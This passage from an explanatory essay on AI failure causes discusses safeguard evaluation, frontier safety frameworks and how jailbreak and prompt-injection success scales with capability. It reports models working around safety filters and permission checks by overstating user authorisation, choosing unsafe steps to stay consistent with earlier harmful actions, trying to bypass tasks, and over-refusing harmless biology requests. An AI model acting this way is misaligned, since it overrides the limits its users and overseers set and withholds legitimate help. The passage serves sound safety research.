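A percentage is an even worse guide for a weapon that could kill many people, because one success may be enough. Developers therefore try to specify which attackers the safeguards must stop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps for a developer: state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and decide whether all this justifies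 deployment. The principles cover only misuse, meaning users' attempts to get harmful information or actions from a model, so they would not help the airline with an agent that misreads its policy.

A companion piece, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, works through a hypothetical case in which a developer hires people to try to get past the safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes, and uses a model of attackers' behaviour to calculate how many would give up. The result is an estimate of risk, but it depends on how many people would attempt such an attack and how persistent they would be, and there is little data on either.

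According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic wanted an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. In October 2026 it announced that an automated system had reached this goal, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters. Such a system tests guardrails much more rigorously than a fixed list of attacks, though state-sponsored teams might still do better.

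### Two arguments for release

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it can't do the dangerous thing, or because it can but safeguards stop people from getting it to do so. These are usually called inability and safeguard arguments, and they need different evidence.

For an inability argument, testers have to get the best performance they can out of the model. They should remove its refusal training and filters, give it good tools and let skilled people work with it. Otherwise they may mistake a refusal or a broken tool for a lack of ability. For a safeguard argument, testers leave the safeguards on and try as hard as they can to get past them.

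A safeguard argument is weak if most attacks fail only because the model is incompetent. Suppose the safeguards let through 62 of 100 attempts to get dangerous instructions, but only two of the answers are usable. The attack success rate is 2%. If the next model gives usable answers to 90% of the attempts that get through, the rate will rise to about 56% with the same safeguards.

Safeguards can also fail by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters were missing from those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a news summary on the brokerage site Webull. Even excellent results against jailbreaks would not have revealed this gap, because nobody had to defeat the filters. A safeguard argument therefore also needs evidence that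 the safeguards are running wherever the developer assumes they are.

An inability argument is simpler, but it stops holding as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. By November, the company had determined that it had met a related threshold in its newer policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this determination rested on what Anthropic expected from future models. Anthropic still judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold itself, "though this assessment is uncertain".

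Anthropic made an inability argument when it decided that Mythos 5.2 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests. Participants used the model on difficult research tasks, and no resulting report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also made frequent errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

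Other results from the same exercise suggest the opposite. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their scores. Better software could fix this without any change to the model, so these problems are not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

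Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that the company hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. This is a serious weakness, because a developer that sets the threshold after seeing the results can always conclude that the model falls slightly short of it.

### How current rules draw the line

In 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The strength of the argument it requires depends on what the model can do and who might exploit it.

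| What the model could do | Whom or what the developer must guard against | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Safeguards are hard to bypass reliably and for long |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-funded teams with trained scientists | Even these teams would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
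| Carry out sabotage from a position of trust | The model itself | It will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Teams backed by leading states, company insiders and the model itself | None of them is likely to cause a catastrophe with the model's help |

The first two rows set bars for resisting attacks. They allow an occasional jailbreak, but not a method that an attacker can reuse. The third row involves no outside attacker, and Anthropic accepts that the argument there may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Once a model becomes more capable, the developer needs other evidence, such as monitoring and tests of whether the model tends to deceive people.

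These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet all of them regardless of what competitors do. It expects to meet the first standard, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. According to Webull, by August 2026 the company was acting as though its models had crossed the first threshold but not the second.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction. A developer can address the risk from malicious users by arguing that the model withstands jailbreaks, that monitoring catches misuse, or that only trusted people have access. If the model itself might cause severe harm on its own, one acceptable argument is that it cannot act autonomously. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also treats misuse and misalignment separately. When a model reaches a critical level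 of ability for misuse, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, before general release. None of the three companies sets a maximum attack success rate that would settle whether a model can be deployed.

Frameworks of this kind deal only with severe harm. The European Union's AI Act covers more everyday risks, and Article 15 separates accidents from attacks for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. One paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people, and mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as remedies. The next requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. The threats it lists include poisoned training data and inputs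 designed to cause mistakes.

Article 15 sets no numerical limit for either kind of failure. It would probably not apply to the airline's agent, since customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even if it did, a lying customer might not count as an unauthorised third party, because the airline invited her to use the chat. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

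### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's recent releases illustrate both arguments. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

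Any inability argument has to hold for both versions, because they have the same abilities, but the safeguard arguments differ. An attacker who wants dangerous help from Fable has to get past its filters, whereas one who wants it from Mythos first has to pass as a legitimate organisation or take over a real one's account. Testing Fable's filters doesn't show how well Anthropic checks applicants for Mythos.

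The first public version, Fable 5, came out in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the solution, which is to have a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer questions that touch on certain risky subjects. This combines the two arguments, since a filter controls access to the stronger model and the fallback is less capable of causing harm.

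Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak of the models' safeguards prompted US export controls, and that by 1 July the models were back with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That rate might be enough for accidental failures, but an attacker who could repeat the technique freely at a 1% success rate would need only about 100 tries on average. The protection therefore also depends on how soon Anthropic notices the attempts and closes the account. The 99% figure also covers only a known technique.

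Fable 5's safeguards were sometimes too strict for honest users. Anthropic had set them cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes block harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false refusals, while still blocking sensitive areas such as virology. False refusals are accidents, so the company can use data from ordinary use to estimate how much they burden users. But it has to attack the looser filter again to find out whether it still stops attackers.

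Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A filter that was good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable successor, even if the filter has not become worse, because the successor gives an attacker more to gain.

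The same essay describes a delay for a different reason. Anthropic limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Filters that stop outsiders from misusing a model would do little to stop the model itself from taking unauthorised actions inside the company, so the two decisions needed separate evidence.

### Does the cause matter to the victim?

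A traveller who loses her seat is equally stranded whether an airline's AI agent misread a rule or a fraudster deceived it. This suggests that the airline should set a single limit on total harm, regardless of cause.

The objection is right about how much each loss should count. But the airline also has to predict future losses, and last month's figures are a much better guide to accidents than to attacks. A month without fraud may only mean that nobody has yet found a trick that works.

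The airline could still add the expected losses from accidents and attacks. Suppose accidents cost it $15,000 a month, and it believes there is a 10% chance each month that a trick will spread and cost $500,000. The expected loss from attacks is $50,000, so the total is $65,000. The accident figure is measured, but the 10% is largely a guess, and changing it to 2% would cut the total to $25,000. If the airline set a limit only on the total, it could miss how much its decision depends on that guess. Capping refunds or locking accounts after repeated refusals would reduce the loss whatever the true chance is.

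Companies may also blame attackers for mistakes that were the companies' own. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that "responsibility should be apportioned based on fault" (quoted and supported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under such a rule, an attack would not automatically excuse the company. A fraudster who uses a new trick may bear most of the blame, but an airline that had known about the trick for months and failed to block it would share the blame.

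## Will more capable models remove these failures?

If the airline waits for a better model instead of fixing its agent, it may solve only part of its problem. A better model should misread the cancellation policy less often, although ordinary mistakes don't always become rarer in use. Dishonest customers will probably keep finding ways to fool it, but how well attacks work depends on who carries them out. If mistakes become rarer and attacks keep working, attacks will make up a growing share of the violations.

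### Fewer mistakes, longer tasks

On a fixed task, larger models usually make fewer mistakes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with no attack, a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) refused about 56% of harmful requests, while one with 14 billion refused 98%. But size does not always help. In the older Pythia family, the smallest and largest models were both right about 61% of the time when judging how helpful answers were, although the largest had some 1,500 times as many parameters.

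*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for how often a bad tool result makes a model give up an answer it would otherwise get right. With the most damaging kind of false search result, this happened 70% of the time for Gemma 4 12B and 49% for the larger Gemma 4 31B. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen3, it happened more often with the 235-billion-parameter model (44%) than with the 30-billion-parameter one (39%).

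Current models also repeat mistakes that earlier agents made. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds reported incidents offline and pairs each with a version that lacks only the suspected cause. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and rarely caused harm in the versions without the suspected cause. In most of the incidents with real-world harm, nobody had attacked the agent. It did its task but missed an ordinary hazard.

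Those rates are higher than we should expect in everyday use, because every case is one in which an agent had already failed. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm with all five models. The models evidently had some ability to avoid the mistake but did not use it without one, so making models more capable in general might not be enough to remove these failures.

People also give better models harder work. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of its steps and a typical task takes 100 steps. If the steps are independent, it breaks a rule in about 9.5% of tasks (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Its successor breaks a rule half as often per step, so the operator gives it tasks of 400 steps. It then breaks a rule in about 18% of tasks (1 − 0.9995⁴⁰⁰). A test on the old tasks would show progress while users saw more failures. The remaining failures may also be harder to anticipate, since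 Hägele and colleagues found a noisy trend towards less consistent mistakes in larger models on the hardest questions.

### What size does against an attack

In their main experiment, Howe and colleagues excluded ordinary errors by counting an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They then ran three automated attacks, each of which added a short string of text to the input.

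Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Among Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones seemed harder to attack on film reviews and on judging harmfulness, but not on spam.

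Size helped most clearly in a test of refusals, where each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted the attack better than the next smaller one. Unlike the classifiers, these chat models had already received safety training, which Howe and colleagues believe works better on larger models. In their own training experiments, which partly support this, they repeatedly attacked each classifier and trained it on the results. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, but more computing power in total.

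Larger models were also better protected against a slightly unfamiliar attack. During training, the added text always came at the end of the input. When the researchers moved it to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained protection slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model, whatever its size, was reliably protected.

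Attackers can also spend more. Howe and colleagues estimated how much computing power an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. The relation is roughly

attacker's computing ∝ (defender's computing)ˢ

If s were 0.5 and the defender doubled the training compute, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much compute (2⁰·⁵) to succeed as often. In the comparison, s was below 1 for every model size, so an attacker who doubled compute along with the defender would succeed more often. But the curves for larger models were more favourable to the defender. If that pattern continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the classifiers tested, which had at most about 12 billion parameters, and it covers only one kind of training. Other defences, such as filters, might give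 the defender the advantage sooner.

### The forecast depends on the attacker

Automated searches for odd strings of text need little understanding of the target. Many attackers instead argue, invent stories and respond to what the model says, so both the attacker's ability and the target's matter. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers of this kind. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so the models would agree to attack, then ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target using four published methods.

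To measure ability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted the scores with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For each target, they fitted a straight line between this gap and the logit of the attack success rate. The line with the median parameters is

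logit(attack success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

About 31% of harmful requests get through when the attacker is exactly as capable as the target (a gap of zero), compared with about 7% when the target is well ahead (a gap of −1). A request counts as getting through if it succeeds at least once in up to 25 tries with the best of the four methods, so a single try would succeed less often.

The table applies the formula to an old model that scores 80% on MMLU-Pro and a new one that scores 90%.

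| Attacker's score | Success against the old model | Success against the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 31% | 10% |
| 90% | 65% | 31% |

Upgrading the model helps a great deal against an attacker who doesn't upgrade. If the attacker upgrades too, the attack success rate stays at 31%. If the operator keeps the old model while attackers move to a better one, the rate rises from 31% to 65%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

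Panfilov and colleagues also used the line to forecast how well human attackers will do. They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and stay at that level, and concluded that human attacks will work less and less often. Under their formula, the human success rate falls to 7% when the target scores about 96%. The forecast therefore depends on a difference of about six percentage points near the top of one multiple-choice test, where a few errors in the answer key could matter. People also learn from one attack to the next, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, and can use AI tools. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, human participants as a group still outperformed automated search.

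The formula's very low predictions are the least trustworthy. Each pairing used 50 harmful requests, so its lowest possible nonzero success rate was 2%. At gaps below −3.5, the formula predicts a success rate of about 0.1% or less, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that the measured rates there did not exceed 20%.

The line also can't show that ability itself protects the target, because more capable models tend to be newer and may have had better safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their test scores would predict, probably because they had unusually heavy safety training. In the Llama 2 models, that training also caused false refusals. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. This pattern and the uneven results for classifiers without safety training suggest that ability mostly helps by making safety training more effective. Ability can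 also give an attacker more options because, as Wei and colleagues pointed out, a more capable model can understand more kinds of disguised request.

Attacking models' scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro predicted their success better than their scores on the science and mathematics parts. This is only a correlation, but it fits the airline's problem, where the attacker has to tell a convincing story.

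### Failures that can grow with ability

Some failures appear mainly in the stronger models. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios in which an agent had already taken three harmful actions, such as filtering research data to suit a conclusion. The model then chose one of four next steps, two safe and two unsafe. Its instructions were neutral in one condition, and in the other they also told the model to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour. The table shows how often some of the models chose an unsafe step.

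| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

The extra instruction raised the rate of unsafe choices by three percentage points in GPT-5.4 nano and by more than 90 in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It did little harm by itself, since no model chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time when the three earlier actions were safe. Reordering the options left the effect largely intact.

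Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the larger models are better at continuing a pattern from their context, a skill that also makes them better agents. If so, the smaller models may be safe here because they are less capable, like a weak web agent that fails to complete an attack. A tester could check this with a harmless history, such as one where the agent always chose the cheapest supplier. If GPT-5.4 nano also ignored that pattern when told to stay consistent, its low rate would be little evidence that it resists harm.

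The scenarios also didn't include a rule against the unsafe steps, and the only instruction about how to choose pointed towards them, so they show that models will follow a bad instruction, not that they will break a clear rule. The exact rates are uncertain too. When Rodríguez Salgado repeated the three-harmful-actions condition in a second experiment, Opus 4.7's rate of choosing an unsafe step fell from 91% to about 70%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 22% to 5%. But the difference between small and large models is much bigger than these changes. He ran each scenario once per condition, with reasoning switched off where possible, and no model had to carry out its choice.

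Other evidence points the opposite way. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) found that weaker models tried to bypass simulated robot tasks in 11.4% of episodes, for instance by searching online for the benchmark, compared with 0.1% for the most advanced models. None of the attempts succeeded. But weaker models presumably get stuck more often, which gives them more reason to look for a shortcut. To find out whether greater ability itself makes models less inclined to bypass a task, testers would have to use tasks that are as hard for the stronger models as for the weaker ones.

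Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports more mixed results. The model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But Anthropic's monitoring caught it working around safety filters and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, which is consistent with goal conflict. AuthorizationBench found no link between how often agents finished their tasks and how often they overstepped their authorisation, so finishing more tasks does not in general protect against this.

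### More time to reason

Developers can also make a model more capable without making it larger by letting it reason for longer before it answers. According to Howe and colleagues, Zaremba and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this reliably makes models harder to attack. The idea is plausible because a model with more time can check whether a request conflicts with its rules.

Later results are less encouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) calls it unclear whether longer reasoning helps a model resist manipulation or whether attacks steer the reasoning towards harm early on. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) supports the second possibility for models that reason about images as well as text. Jailbreaks succeeded up to 64% of the time, and cutting the reasoning short did little to stop them. Redirecting the first few steps towards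 safety worked much better. The content of the early reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the length of the whole.

More reasoning can also make a misled agent better at doing what the attacker wants. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), prompt injections against one model succeeded more often with reasoning turned on in nearly every setting. In AuthorizationBench, where no attacker adapts to the model, greater reasoning effort made almost no overall difference to how often agents exceeded their authorization. More reasoning may still help a model that has learned what to check for, but it isn't a dependable defence by itself.

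### Size, training and filters in recent models

Prompt injection has become harder in recent models. Claude Opus 5, for example, did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection test by the same firm, and in September it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. The improvement is not limited to the most capable models, since the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 also resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

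The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older figures, apparently from a different test. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If every case had been equally easy to attack, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. Opus 5 brought improvements, but OpenAI's view is that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

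Refusals of harmful requests have not improved as steadily. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Opus 5, but it refused 85.7% of 112 malicious computer tasks, while Opus 5 refused 93.8%, or about nine more. Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious coding requests, 90.3% compared with 83.6%. It also accepted claims of authority that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This would be worse for the airline, because a lying customer makes that kind of claim.

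A new release usually changes the model's size, its safety training and the filters around it at once, so a better score doesn't show which change helped. The September injection tests, for example, include Anthropic's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores measure the whole system. A user who ran the new model without the fallback might get different results.

Comparisons that change only one layer are more informative. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Adding safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without added safeguards, so the setting mattered more than the safeguards. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and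 Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) likewise found that added defences helped open models against simple attacks but less against long, complex ones.

A system prompt can hide a change in the model itself. On requests that could encourage disordered eating, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer 4.3% of the time without a system prompt, up from 2.1% for Fable 5. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its own chat service, the rates were 0.6% for Fable 5.1 and 0.4% for Fable 5. Tests of the chat service alone would have shown little difference between the models, but a company that moved its own product from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 without such a prompt would have had about twice as many harmful answers to these requests.

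A developer could separate the effects of model size, safety training and filters by taking several sizes of one model family, giving each the same safety training, and keeping a copy of each without it. The same adaptive attackers would then get the same number of tries against every version, with and without filters. Howe and colleagues did something close to this for size and training, but with small models and no filters.

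### A forecast for each cause

These forecasts assume that developers continue to use roughly today's kinds of training. Confidence refers to the direction of the change, not its size.

| Cause | Forecast | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Rates fall on tasks of the same length and difficulty, but may not fall in use as tasks grow longer | High for fixed tasks, moderate for actual use | Two successive models improve on general tests but misapply simple rules as often as before in short, clean contexts |
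| Distribution shift | Known gaps shrink as developers train on them, while new uses open others | Moderate | Larger models with the same safety training do no better than smaller ones on newly written, unfamiliar inputs |
| Adversarial exploitation | An attacker with fixed skills and tools succeeds less often, but one whose tools keep pace still succeeds with enough tries | Moderate for the first part, lower for the second | Attackers with the newest models and hundreds of tries fail on several new tests, without a rise in false refusals |
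| Goal conflict | Greater ability alone brings no steady fall, and changes in training matter more | Low | Across several families with matched training, larger models break known rules less often under equal pressure and on equally hard tasks |

The forecast for distribution shift is based partly on the gap between languages. Atil and colleagues found that this gap can reopen under attack even after it has nearly closed on plain requests. Howe and colleagues' results also support the forecast, because larger models extended their protection to a small change in the attack but not to a large one.

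Even if both parts of the forecast come true for attacks, the airline's losses could rise or fall. If most dishonest customers keep telling the same simple stories, a better agent will refuse more of them. If a cheap tool starts writing the stories for them, losses could rise even though the agent has improved. The airline can measure the agent's improvement by rerunning last year's attacks on the new agent and checking how far their success rate drops. Running this year's attacks on the old agent and checking how far the success rate rises would measure how much the attackers have improved.

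Confidence is lowest for goal conflict because the best evidence is contradictory and much of it doesn't separate the effect of ability from other factors. The large models in *History Anchors* may have been following a bad instruction well, and the weak models in *RoboUniverse-10K* may have sought shortcuts only because they were stuck. A developer could also change the trend directly by rewarding models less for finishing a task when finishing it requires breaking a rule.
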